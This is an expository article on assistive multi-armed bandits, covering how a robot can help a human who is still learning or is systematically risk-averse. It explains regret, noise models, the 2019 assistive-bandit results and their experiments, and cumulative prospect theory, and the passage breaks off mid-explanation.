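# Assistive multi-armed bandits with systematically biased humans

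## Bandits, noisy choices and biased choices

An assistive multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who repeatedly face the same decision. In each round, the person proposes one of several options with unknown payoffs, and the robot decides which option they take. The person then sees the payoff, while the robot sees at most part of it. The model is part of research on how machines can learn people's goals from their behaviour. Researchers use it to study how a robot can help someone who is still learning what is good for them and whose choices may err in a predictable direction.

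*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) considers a household robot that receives vague orders such as "Fetch me some food for lunch." Suppose it can fetch lunch from two kitchens. The first always delivers a decent meal, worth 5 points of satisfaction to the owner. Half of the second kitchen's meals are excellent (12 points) and half are inedible (0 points), so they average 6. The robot knows none of these numbers. It only sees that the owner, after trying both kitchens, asks for the first one nearly every day.

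How the robot should respond to those requests depends on why the owner made them. Taken at face value, they mean that the first kitchen is better and the robot should keep going there. But the owner may have had two bad meals from the second kitchen early on and given up too soon, in which case a helpful robot would bring a few more meals from it. Or the owner may know both kitchens well and feel the inedible meals more strongly than the points warrant. More samples would then change nothing, and the robot would have to work out the distortion and allow for it. The owner may also be right that a reliable lunch is worth giving up a point a day. Bandit mathematics cannot settle this, because its measure of success is already the average payoff.

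### The bandit problem

Multi-armed bandits are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and can find out what a machine pays only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which a player pulls one of several arms, or options, in each of T rounds. Each pull yields a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution. The player learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given. Medical trials were the original application, with treatments as the arms and patients' health as the reward. A news site that picks a headline for each visitor faces the same problem.

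On each pull, the player can exploit, by taking the arm that has given the best rewards so far, or explore, by trying another arm to learn more about it. Too little exploration leaves a good arm undiscovered, and too much wastes rounds on arms the player already knows are poor.

Regret is the usual measure of how well a player handles this trade-off. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the gap between the total reward that the best policy could have earned and the total that the learner did earn. For a bandit, write μ\* for the mean reward of the best arm, μ(a_t) for the mean of the arm pulled in round t, and n_k for the number of times the player has pulled arm k. Then

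$$R(T) \;=\; \mu^{*}T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)\;=\;\sum_{k}(\mu^{*}-\mu_k)\,n_k .$$

In the right-hand form, each arm contributes the gap between its mean reward and the best arm's, multiplied by the number of times the player chose it. An owner who orders the safe lunch 300 times has a regret of 300 points, since each order falls one point short of the gamble's average. The formula uses mean rewards rather than the rewards the player happened to get, so an inedible meal from the second kitchen adds no regret.

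A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round, R(T)/T, tends to 0 as T grows. This is a weak requirement, because a consistent player may keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. The owner who always orders the safe lunch does not meet even this requirement, since the average regret is one point after both 300 and 3,000 lunches. The expected regret of good bandit strategies grows only with the logarithm of T, so going from 300 rounds to 3,000 raises the total by about 40 per cent, while the average per round falls to roughly a seventh of what it was. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) cites the classical result that no strategy can beat logarithmic growth on every bandit.

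Two such strategies recur in the work on assistive bandits. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player pulls that arm more often, and picks the arm with the highest score. The rule can therefore pick an arm because its average reward is high or because the player has hardly tried it. Slivkins proves that the rule's regret is logarithmic.

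Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with that arm's current probability of being the best. The method dates from 1933, but *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that its regret is logarithmic.

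### From choices back to rewards

Unlike the gambler, the robot in the lunch example has to infer what the arms are worth from which ones its owner asks for. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the general study of this task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) follows Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) in defining IRL as using measurements of an actor's behaviour over time to determine the reward function the actor is optimising. Early methods assumed that the behaviour was optimal.

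Without such an assumption, the task has no answer. The owner's steady requests for the safe lunch could mean that the second kitchen is worse and the owner chooses perfectly. They fit equally well if the second kitchen is better but the owner avoids gambles. The owner might even always name whichever kitchen comes first on the list, in which case the requests carry no information about food. Lawrence Chan, first author of the 2019 paper, writes in *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) that any behaviour can be explained as the rational pursuit of a preference, as pure bias, or as a mixture of the two. The observer has to supply what *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls a "model of behavior", a rule linking rewards to choices that the observer can invert to infer rewards. Even then, more than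 one reward function is usually compatible with the observed choices.

Nobody chooses perfectly, so the usual rules allow for error. The simplest is the ε-optimal model. The person knows which arm is best and picks it with probability 1 − ε; with the remaining probability ε the person picks an arm at random. With N arms this gives

$$P(\text{best arm}) = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{N},\qquad P(\text{any other arm})=\frac{\varepsilon}{N}.$$

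With two kitchens and ε = 0.2, an ε-optimal owner would order from the better kitchen nine times in ten, whether that kitchen was better by one point or by ten.

The Boltzmann model, also known as softmax, makes the error depend on what is at stake. The probability of choosing arm a rises with the exponential of its reward R(a):

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta R(b))}.$$

The rationality coefficient, β ≥ 0, sets how reliably the person chooses the best arm. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best arm approaches 1. With β = 1 and lunches worth 6 and 5 points, the owner would choose the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the better lunch were worth 9 points, the owner would choose it 98 per cent of the time. Economists have long used the same formula, which they call the logit model.

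The Boltzmann model is appealing partly because it assumes so little. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it as the maximum-entropy distribution for a person whose choices are good enough on average, with no further assumption about how the person goes wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, random-utility models, in which the person maximises a randomly disturbed version of the true values. Still, the Boltzmann model is the default, and it is used well beyond robotics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that they normally fit those comparisons with a Boltzmann model and a fixed β. This treats every departure from the true reward as uniform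 random noise.

### Noise and bias

Both formulas give the best arm the highest probability, as long as ε is below 1 and β is above 0, so a robot can find that arm by counting choices for long enough. Noise in this sense is error with no consistent direction, and it averages out over many choices. For the Boltzmann owner with β = 1 and lunches worth 6 and 5 points, the chance that the worse kitchen is ahead in the count is about 3 per cent after ten requests and less than one in a million after a hundred.

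A systematic bias is a departure from the best choice in a predictable direction, so it does not average out. Suppose the owner experiences an inedible meal as a loss of 4 points, though its true score is 0. The second kitchen then seems worth 4, the average of 12 and −4, and the first kitchen's steady 5 looks better. With the same Boltzmann noise as before, the owner asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time. A robot that counts requests will now settle on the wrong kitchen with the same near-certainty as it found the right one before, and more data will only make it more confident.

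One way to handle such a bias is to adjust β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy-rational model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that overestimating β is especially harmful. Horter and colleagues go further and lower β for individual comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased. Both are sensible precautions, since a low β stops the robot from reading too much into doubtful choices. But lowering β only makes the robot trust the owner's requests less. It gives no information about which way they lean, so it cannot by itself move the second kitchen back above the first.

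### Three sources of a poor choice

The noise models describe random error. The owner knows that the second kitchen is better on average but names the other one through haste or inattention, and this mistake does not affect the next day's choice.

An owner who is still learning makes a different kind of mistake, because their choices determine what they find out. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a greedy learner, who always takes the arm with the best estimate so far. Three arms pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the learner initially estimates each at 0.5. If the learner happens to begin with the worst arm and wins twice, its estimate rises above 0.5 while the others stay at 0.5. The learner keeps pulling that arm, the estimate settles near its true value of 0.7, and the learner never tries the better arms. Chan and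 colleagues call this kind of mistake "stateful and self-reinforcing", and argue that the standard noise assumptions describe it badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related point that the Boltzmann formula does not in itself model learning or exploration. To represent a learner, the paper has to add a separate assumption that the person's estimates approach the true rewards over time.

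A robot can help an inexperienced owner by bringing a dozen meals from the neglected kitchen, which gives the owner the missing evidence. This doesn't correct distorted perception. An owner with distorted perception has eaten from both kitchens many times and remembers correctly how often the meals from each were good, but gives the outcomes or their probabilities different weights from those used to calculate the average. Koller and colleagues simulate a human of this sort, who aims only to maximise the return but falls short because of a biased view of each arm's rewards. The bias is risk aversion. People tend to prefer small gains that vary little to large gains that vary a lot, although they will take more risk to avoid a big loss.

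A few days of requests are not enough to distinguish these cases, because all three owners may order the safe lunch each day. The cases can also occur together. A person with a distorted view of risk is often still learning, and the distortion affects which arms they try.

### Where the problem came from

The assistive bandit grew out of two objections that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised to using IRL to build helpful machines. A robot that copies the human's reward function would, after watching somebody make coffee, try to get coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts efficiently, and a person who does so is often a poor teacher. They proposed a game in which the human and robot act together and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach. Such games are now called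 assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits their introduction to earlier work by Alan Fern and colleagues, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Fern's version treats the human as part of the environment and does not optimise the human's decisions.

The 2016 game assumes that people know their own reward function. According to Chan's retrospective, the group at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI found this strange in the summer of 2017, because it is hard to know whether one likes durian before tasting it. They set out to study a human who has access to the reward only by experiencing it. They began with a general theory titled "cooperative reinforcement learning", narrowed it to bandits after a machine-learning conference rejected it, and published it in 2019 as *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Its simulated humans learned in various ways, but none had a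 distorted view of risk. Koller and colleagues, at the Technical University of Vienna, added that distortion two years later in a short paper. They argued that robots built for the earlier human models would only learn to replicate the bias.

Little work has built directly on the 2019 paper. Chan thinks nobody in AI safety has really done so, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models, and because a cruder method, training a reward model on human preferences, had become the default by 2022. Theoretical work on related problems continues. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game between a human and an assistant. It nearly reverses the 2019 paper's assumptions about who knows what, since the human knows the preferences from the start and the assistant sees the reward after every round.

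## How the human and the robot share each choice

The 2019 model by Chan and colleagues starts with an ordinary bandit with N arms, whose reward distributions are drawn from a known prior and then stay fixed. Neither the human nor the robot knows the rewards at the start. In each round the human proposes an arm, h_t, and the robot pulls an arm, a_t, which may be different. The human then sees a_t and the reward, r_t, but the robot never sees the reward. The arrangement resembles teleoperation, in which an operator sends commands and a machine decides how to carry them out.

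What each side can take into account follows from what it has seen:

$$h_t = H_t(a_1,r_1,\dots,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t = A_t(h_1,a_1,\dots,h_{t-1},a_{t-1},h_t).$$

The human policy, H, uses past pulls and rewards to make the next proposal. The robot's strategy, A, uses past proposals, past pulls and the current proposal to choose which arm to pull. The robot doesn't see the rewards, so the lunch robot, for instance, can only guess from the next day's request what its owner thought of a meal.

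Regret depends on the arms the robot pulls, so a human proposal adds regret only if the robot acts on it. The robot also controls what the human learns, since the human sees rewards only from the arms the robot pulls. The robot can always copy every proposal, so for any human policy there is a robot that does no worse than the human alone. But a robot that helps a learner can't know more about the rewards than the learner has seen, so the pair cannot beat the best player of the ordinary bandit. Chan and colleagues remark that, viewed this way, improving on the human seems "hopelessly difficult", because the robot must help someone who has strictly better information. The robot can still improve on the human, since people often make poor use of what they have seen.

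### When the human knows the arms, and when they are learning

The easiest person to help is one who already knows what every arm is worth and errs only at random. Let f_i be the probability that this person proposes arm i, the same in every round and independent of earlier rounds, and suppose that the best arm, j\*, has the highest probability. The robot simply pulls the arm that the person has proposed most often so far. Proposition 1 of the 2019 paper bounds its expected regret:

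$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)]\;\le\;\sum_{i\neq j^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}}-\sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}.$$

T does not appear on the right, so the total stays below the same figure however long the game lasts. The robot can choose wrongly in round t only if some worse arm i has at least as many proposals as the best one. For each such arm, the probability of this is at most exp(−t(√f_{j\*} − √f_i)²), by a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count is likely to stray from its expected value. These bounds shrink by a constant factor each round, so their sum is finite even over infinitely many rounds.

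In the lunch example, the safe kitchen always delivers 5 points, and the risky kitchen, which is the better one, delivers 12 or 0. If the owner orders from the risky kitchen nine times in ten, total regret with the robot is at most 2.5 points, however many lunches they order. Without the robot, the same owner loses about 100 points over 1,000 lunches. For a Boltzmann owner, who picks the better kitchen 73 per cent of the time, the bound is about 9 points, compared with a loss of about 270 points alone over the same 1,000 lunches. Regret doesn't keep growing logarithmically, as it does for ordinary bandit players, because the owner has already learned which kitchen is better.

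Proposition 3 gives a looser version, in which the same robot is consistent if the human proposes the best arm most often, even without independence between rounds.

Proposition 2 deals with a noisily greedy human, who proposes the arm with the highest observed average reward more often than any other. That arm may not be the best one, so the robot reserves some rounds for exploration, when it pulls a predetermined arm whatever the human proposes. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the human has proposed most often. The exploration rounds become rarer, and their share of all rounds falls to zero, but they never stop, so the robot pulls every arm infinitely often.

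A robot could, for example, explore on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between the two kitchens. Over 10,000 lunches it would explore 100 times. Half of those trips would go to the safe kitchen and lose a point each, an average loss of 0.005 points per lunch. Because both kitchens keep getting visits, the owner's averages approach the true ones. Eventually the better kitchen has the higher average and keeps it. It then receives most of the requests, and its total number of requests overtakes the other's. After that, the robot loses points only on exploration days.

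The robot has then corrected for both the owner's failure to explore and the owner's random slips. But the proposition doesn't limit how long this takes. A few bad meals at the start can give the wrong kitchen a large lead that has to wear off first.

Unlike the robot in Proposition 1, this one explores, and Proposition 4 shows what happens without exploration. Chan and colleagues use a "1½-arm bandit", in which the human knows the average of one arm but not the other. Suppose the owner knows that the safe kitchen is worth 5, has never tried the risky one, and is greedy, always asking for the kitchen with the best average so far. On the first day the owner asks for the risky kitchen out of curiosity. The robot fetches a meal that turns out to be inedible, as happens half the time. The owner's average for that kitchen is now 0, so the next request is for the safe kitchen.

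Each kitchen now has one request. Suppose the robot breaks ties in favour of the latest request, so it brings the safe lunch. The owner learns nothing new from it and asks for it again, making the count two to one, and neither the owner nor the robot ever changes course. With probability one half, the pair therefore loses a point per lunch forever.

The general proof has the same two steps. It shows that once the human proposes the known arm and the robot pulls it in the same round, both will keep doing so, and that such a round occurs with positive probability. The proposal and the pull are both necessary. Suppose the owner's first three risky meals had been worth 12, 0 and 0. The average would have dropped to 4, and the owner would have requested the safe kitchen. But the robot, having received three requests for the risky kitchen and one for the safe, would have fetched another risky meal.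 If that meal had been worth 12, the average would have returned to 6 and the owner would have gone back to requesting the risky kitchen.

A greedy owner meets the condition of Proposition 2, so a robot that explored less and less often over time would have corrected this owner's mistake. The robot that picks the most-proposed arm fails because it treats the requests as coming from someone who knows both kitchens, when they all result from one bad meal. Looking back in 2026, Chan considered this the paper's main result.

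Propositions 1 to 3 assume that the human's most frequent proposal is the arm with the best average, true or observed. The owner with a distorted view of risk violates this assumption, so the robot of Proposition 2 would keep exploring and serve the safe lunch on nearly all days when it isn't exploring.

### Proposals as messages

Consistency is a low bar, and Chan and colleagues go on to ask when the pair can reach logarithmic regret. If the human does so alone, copying is enough. One might expect that in general the better a person plays alone, the better the pair will do, but this turns out to be false. The counterexample is an old rule for bandits that pay either 1 or 0. Win-stay-lose-shift proposes the last arm again if it paid 1, and otherwise proposes one of the other arms at random:

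$$h_t=\begin{cases}a_{t-1} & \text{if } r_{t-1}=1,\\ \text{a random arm other than } a_{t-1} & \text{if } r_{t-1}=0.\end{cases}$$

Without the robot's help, the rule is not even consistent. If two arms give a reward 90 and 50 per cent of the time, a human following the rule leaves the better arm after one pull in ten and the worse arm after one pull in two. The human therefore spends a sixth of all rounds on the worse arm and, however long they play, averages about 0.07 points less per round than they would by always pulling the better arm.

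With a robot, however, the rule's weakness doesn't matter and its transparency does. The human proposes the arm just pulled if and only if that arm paid 1, so every proposal tells the robot the previous reward. Here is a possible run with three arms, X, Y and Z:

| Round | Human proposes | Robot infers | Robot pulls | Reward (only the human sees it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | nothing yet | X | 1 |
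| 2 | X (stays) | X paid 1 | Y | 0 |
| 3 | Z (shifts) | Y paid 0 | Z | 1 |
| 4 | Z (stays) | Z paid 1 | X | 0 |
| 5 | Y (shifts) | X paid 0 | Z | 1 |

By round 5 the robot has learned that X gave a reward on one of two pulls, Y gave none on its only pull, and Z gave one on its only pull. The human proposes Y, the arm with the worst record, because the human's rule shifts at random. The robot pulls Z. Because it learns each reward before its next decision, it can run any bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself, and by Proposition 5 the pair can match the optimal regret for the ordinary bandit. The human need not play sensibly. The robot could just as easily help someone who proposed one fixed arm after every win and another after every loss. The 2019 paper calls the result surprising, though Chan now thinks it was fairly obvious.

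The proof relies on rewards having only two values, but the lunch rewards have three. If the owner stays with a kitchen after any edible meal and switches after an inedible one, the robot could learn from the requests that the safe kitchen never fails and the risky one fails half the time. It could not learn that the risky kitchen's good meals are worth 12 points and the safe kitchen's only 5. A robot that knew only the failure rates would choose the safe kitchen.

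Proposition 6 turns the point about communication into a general requirement. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If the robot pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t), then the proposals so far must carry at least this much information about which arm is best:

$$I(j^*;h_1,\dots,h_t)\;\ge\;(1-f(t))\log_2 N-1.$$

The proof treats the robot as guessing the best arm from the human's proposals. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a guesser who is rarely wrong must have little uncertainty left. With 1,024 arms, identifying the best one takes 10 bits, and a robot that is wrong at most a tenth of the time must get at least 8 of those bits from the human. With four arms, it needs at least 0.8 bits out of 2. With two arms, the bound is never above zero, so it doesn't require the lunch owner's proposals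 to carry any information.

Corollary 7 adds that the proposals must carry at least as much information about the pulls and rewards the human has seen, because the human learns about the best arm only from those. The robot therefore shares responsibility for what the human can communicate, since the human can't report on an arm the robot never pulls. Chan and colleagues infer that a robot that always pulls its current best guess cannot reach logarithmic regret with a learning human, because the pair has to sample every arm often enough.

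A person's choices can be informative in this sense without being good. With two arms, a person who reliably proposes the worse one tells the robot as much as a person who reliably proposes the better one, provided the robot knows which person it is helping. So a predictable bias need not make someone harder to help if the robot knows the bias.

Skilled learners' choices, however, can be poor evidence of what they believe about the arms. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies the inverse bandit, in which an observer watches the choices but cannot influence them. Once a learner has settled on one arm, very different beliefs about the other arms lead to almost the same behaviour, so the paper estimates those beliefs only from rounds in which the learner is still exploring. This matters little if the observer only wants a ranking. Counting pulls is enough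 to rank the arms, while estimating their rewards is much harder (*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, 2021). But a robot that has to correct for a bias cannot take the ranking as given, and needs some idea of how large the rewards are.

### Simulated humans and trained robots

The propositions show that good robots exist for certain human policies. Finding the best robot for a given human is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the planner cannot observe the full state. The robot does not see the arms' payoffs or what the human currently believes about them. According to Chan's retrospective, the human's beliefs are harder to handle than the payoffs. In the 2016 assistance game, the robot needed a probability distribution over the human's reward function. Here it needs a distribution over the human's own distribution, and the planning software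 of the time scaled badly to such problems.

Chan and colleagues trained the robot, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one round to the next, by trial and error in simulation. In each round, the network received the arm it had last pulled and the human's new proposal, and it returned a probability for each arm. A simulator drew payoffs from the prior and ran whole games between the network and a simulated human. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusted the network to increase its reward. The rewards were used in training, but the network never received them as input. For each type of human, training took 100 updates of 5,000 games each.

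Every game had four arms and 50 rounds. An arm paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid 0. On average the best of four such arms pays off 80 per cent of the time, so a player who chose at random would have an expected regret of 15. The experiments used five simulated learners:

- ε-greedy, which picks the arm with the best record 90 per cent of the time and otherwise a random arm
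- win-stay-lose-shift
- Thompson sampling
- upper credible limit (UCL), a relative of UCB with random noise, which other researchers had proposed as a model of how people play bandits
- the Gittins index, the optimal rule for an endless bandit in which later rewards count for less

A sixth simulated human, the ε-optimal one, knew the payoffs from the start and served as a baseline.

In the first experiment, the robot could only observe. It watched the human make five choices and updated its beliefs about the four payoff probabilities, using either the correct model of the human or the assumption that the human was ε-optimal. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the robot finally assigned to the true payoff probabilities. With no observations, the score would be 0, so a negative score means that watching made the estimate worse.

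| Simulated human | Observer uses the correct model | Observer assumes an ε-optimal human |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| ε-optimal | 1.55 | (same model) |

For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed they were noisy experts ended up with a worse estimate of the payoffs than before watching them. The first column also shows how much the learners differ in what their choices reveal. With natural logarithms, 0.95 means that the observer's probability density at the true payoffs rose to about 2.6 times its original value. For Thompson sampling and UCL, even a correctly informed observer learned almost nothing from five choices. Both rules involve a good deal of randomness, and five rounds provide little data.

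In the main experiment the robot chose the arms. With the correct model, it helped all four learners that left room for improvement. Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most, 3.75 points over 50 rounds, while Thompson sampling gained only 0.60. With help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted policy. By Proposition 5 the gap could be zero, and Chan and colleagues attribute it to imperfect training. The same explanation applies to the Gittins index, which did slightly worse with the robot than without it, even though a robot that only copied its choices would have done no harm. All these differences are statistically significant, but with 100,000 simulated games per condition even small differences would be, so their sizes are more informative.

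Robots trained on the assumption that the human was ε-optimal led to higher regret than no robot at all for every learner except UCL. For win-stay-lose-shift, regret was at least double what the correctly trained robot achieved. Proposition 4 describes this effect in the limit, and here it appeared within 50 rounds. Chan and colleagues also paired robots trained for one kind of learner with other kinds, and these mismatches could also be harmful.

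They then tested the information requirement. For a dozen human policies, they computed the mutual information between the best arm and the first five proposals, and compared it with the assisted pair's regret. The correlation was −0.82, so pairs whose humans revealed more early on tended to have lower regret. Most of these policies were variants of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling that differed in how random they were, and within each family the less random versions were easier to help. The correlation is good evidence for that trend, but weaker evidence about learners in general, since the policies came from so few families.

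### Who acts first

In the basic model, the human can propose an arm without it being pulled, but in everyday life, people often get what they ask for. Chan and colleagues tried two other arrangements in which the human's choices always take effect. In the turn-taking version, the human and robot alternate, so the robot has to act early, when it knows little, and the human still acts late, when the robot may already have found the best arm and the human may choose a worse one. In the preemptive version, the robot decides at the start of each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human choose. It sees what the human would choose only if it lets the human choose, so it has to trade off information against reward.

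The robot still lowered the regret of ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL in both versions, and less random learners were still easier to help. A robot that ignored the human's learning did worse than no robot in almost every case. Win-stay-lose-shift became much less attractive because every uninformed shift now used up a real pull.

The preemptive version also makes the robot's strategy easy to see, because each round shows whether it chose to act or watch. The trained robots went through three phases. They first pulled the arms about equally often, so that the human could estimate each one well. Then they watched what the human chose. For the remaining rounds, they pulled the arm they estimated to be best. Robots trained to help an ε-optimal human skipped the initial exploration, as expected, since that human has nothing to learn.

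A household robot following this pattern would bring several meals from each kitchen, let the owner order freely for a while, and then keep going to the owner's favourite. This would work very well for an owner who had given up on the risky kitchen after two bad meals. But if the owner had a distorted view of risk, the robot would settle on the wrong kitchen even after giving both a fair trial.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) arrives at a similar pattern for recommender systems, this time with proofs. It reverses the roles, so the system proposes an item and the user accepts or rejects it. Only the user learns how good an accepted item was. The user keeps a confidence interval for each item and rejects an item only if its interval lies wholly below another's. Early rejections are unreliable because the user has little experience,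 so the algorithm doesn't drop rejected items at first. It cycles through the items, recommending each one until the user rejects it, and ends this phase once the user has accepted a set number of items. It then always recommends the item with the fewest acceptances and drops any item the user rejects, until one is left.

If the system saw the rewards, the number of recommendations needed to find the best item with failure probability δ would grow in proportion to log(1/δ). When the system sees only whether a learning user accepts or rejects each item, the number grows in proportion to 1/δ, and Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Cutting the risk of failure from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent then multiplies the part of this number that depends on δ by 100 instead of by 3. In a simulation with 20 items and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent, their algorithm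 found the best item every time, after about 4,000 recommendations. A leading method that treated the answers as ordinary rewards stopped after about 3,200 and was right 94.7 per cent of the time. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) studies a related setting in which the system offers two options and sees only which one the user takes. In both papers, the user's estimates may be poor at first but are not persistently biased.

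### Limits of the 2019 model

The 2019 paper lists two limitations. Only the human's knowledge changes in a bandit, whereas in most real tasks actions also change the situation people face later. The paper also uses simple bandit algorithms to model people. Chan was more critical in a 2026 retrospective. Chan still thought that the core idea was right, but worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and said that the move to bandits had removed most of what made the original, more general framework interesting. Chan thought a small application to data from real people would have been more valuable than several of the theorems and experiments. Chan also objected to finding the robots by training a network by brute force, because this doesn't address how a practical algorithm should account for human learning.

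Chan ran a conventional planner for hours on some of the environments and confirmed that the trained networks performed close to the best possible there, although little of this appears in the published version. The networks are therefore reasonable evidence of what a robot could achieve, but much weaker evidence of how to build one, because each network trained for half a million games with the exact human policy it was later tested with.

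The lack of human data is the more serious gap. Every guarantee in the paper depends on an assumption about the human policy, but no experiment tested whether people behave like any of the five simulated learners.

### When the human knows and the assistant sees rewards

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* removes both difficulties that define the 2019 model. In each round, the human knows the current preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees that action but not the preference, then takes its own action. Both then see the reward, which depends on the two actions and the preference.

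The human and the assistant still have to coordinate. The human's action must be useful in itself and also signal what the assistant should do, but the two start without a shared code. With ten preferences and five actions on each side, there are about 30 billion possible pairs of policies. The paper measures success by assistance regret, the shortfall against the best pair in hindsight, and gives efficient algorithms whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of that pair's reward. The shortfall from this fraction grows over T rounds no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, or √T if the two sides agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

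The algorithms work because the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. For each human action, the assistant runs a separate learning routine to find which response earns the most. With an agreed code, the human can signal a change of policy through a string of actions, much as a human following win-stay-lose-shift reveals rewards through proposals. But the human in this game follows an algorithm that the researchers designed, while the robot in the 2019 paper has to cope with whatever policy the human has.

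Seeing the reward makes an even larger difference. A household robot that saw the true score of every lunch could compare the two kitchens directly, and the owner's requests, biased or not, would hardly matter. Koller and colleagues let their robot see what kind of outcome occurred, but not how much it is worth.

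## Why a noise model cannot represent risk aversion

A robot that sees which outcomes occurred still has to infer from the owner's requests how much the owner values each one. This requires a model of how rewards lead to choices. The usual one, the Boltzmann model, cannot describe a risk-averse owner at any value of its rationality coefficient. That coefficient was β in the formulas above, but it is θ from here on because cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the alternative that Koller and colleagues use, has its own β.

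Take two options, a and b. Dividing the Boltzmann probability of one by that of the other removes the shared denominator:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\exp\bigl(\theta\,(R(a)-R(b))\bigr).$$

If a has the higher expected reward, the exponent is zero or positive for every θ ≥ 0, so a is at least as likely as b. Raising θ widens the gap between the two probabilities, and lowering it narrows the gap until they are equal at θ = 0. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that if a person usually picks the worse option, the closest the model can come is random choice.

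Their example is a choice between $100 for sure and $130 with probability 0.8. People tend to take the sure $100, although the gamble pays $104 on average. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing the sure option is 1/(1 + exp(4θ)), which is one half at θ = 0 and falls as θ grows. If 70 people in 100 take the sure money, the best-fitting nonnegative θ is 0. A robot using that value would predict that the same people choose $100 as often as $130 even when both are certain. A negative θ would fit the 70, but it would also imply that these people nearly always choose a certain $100 over a certain $130. Letting θ vary from one choice to the next, as Horter and colleagues do for comparisons that look biased, doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each value of θ.

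### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, found that people underweight outcomes that are probable compared with outcomes that are certain. They called this the certainty effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory into its cumulative form, which models people as distorting both the outcomes of a gamble and their probabilities.

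The value function handles the outcomes. It measures each outcome x from a reference point, here 0, and treats everything above that point as a gain and everything below it as a loss:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

The exponents α and β set how quickly people become less sensitive as gains and losses grow. At 1, sensitivity stays constant. The median estimate for both in the 1992 experiment was 0.88, at which doubling a gain multiplies its perceived value by only 1.84. This curvature makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses. The parameter λ, whose median was 2.25, sets how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. The median participant would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other side of the bet paid at least $202.

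Probabilities pass through two weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses:

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}},\qquad w^{-}(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\bigl(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\bigr)^{1/\delta}}.$$

If γ and δ are 1, people perceive probabilities correctly. At smaller values, they treat low probabilities as higher than they are, and moderate and high ones as lower. At the median γ of 0.61, a 5 per cent chance of a gain counts as 13 per cent, an even chance as 42 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance as 79 per cent. The median δ was 0.69, so the distortion was slightly milder for losses.

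The cumulative rule then turns these functions into a decision weight for each outcome. For a gain, the weight is the distorted probability of doing at least that well minus the distorted probability of doing strictly better. For a loss, it is the distorted probability of doing at least that badly minus the distorted probability of doing strictly worse:

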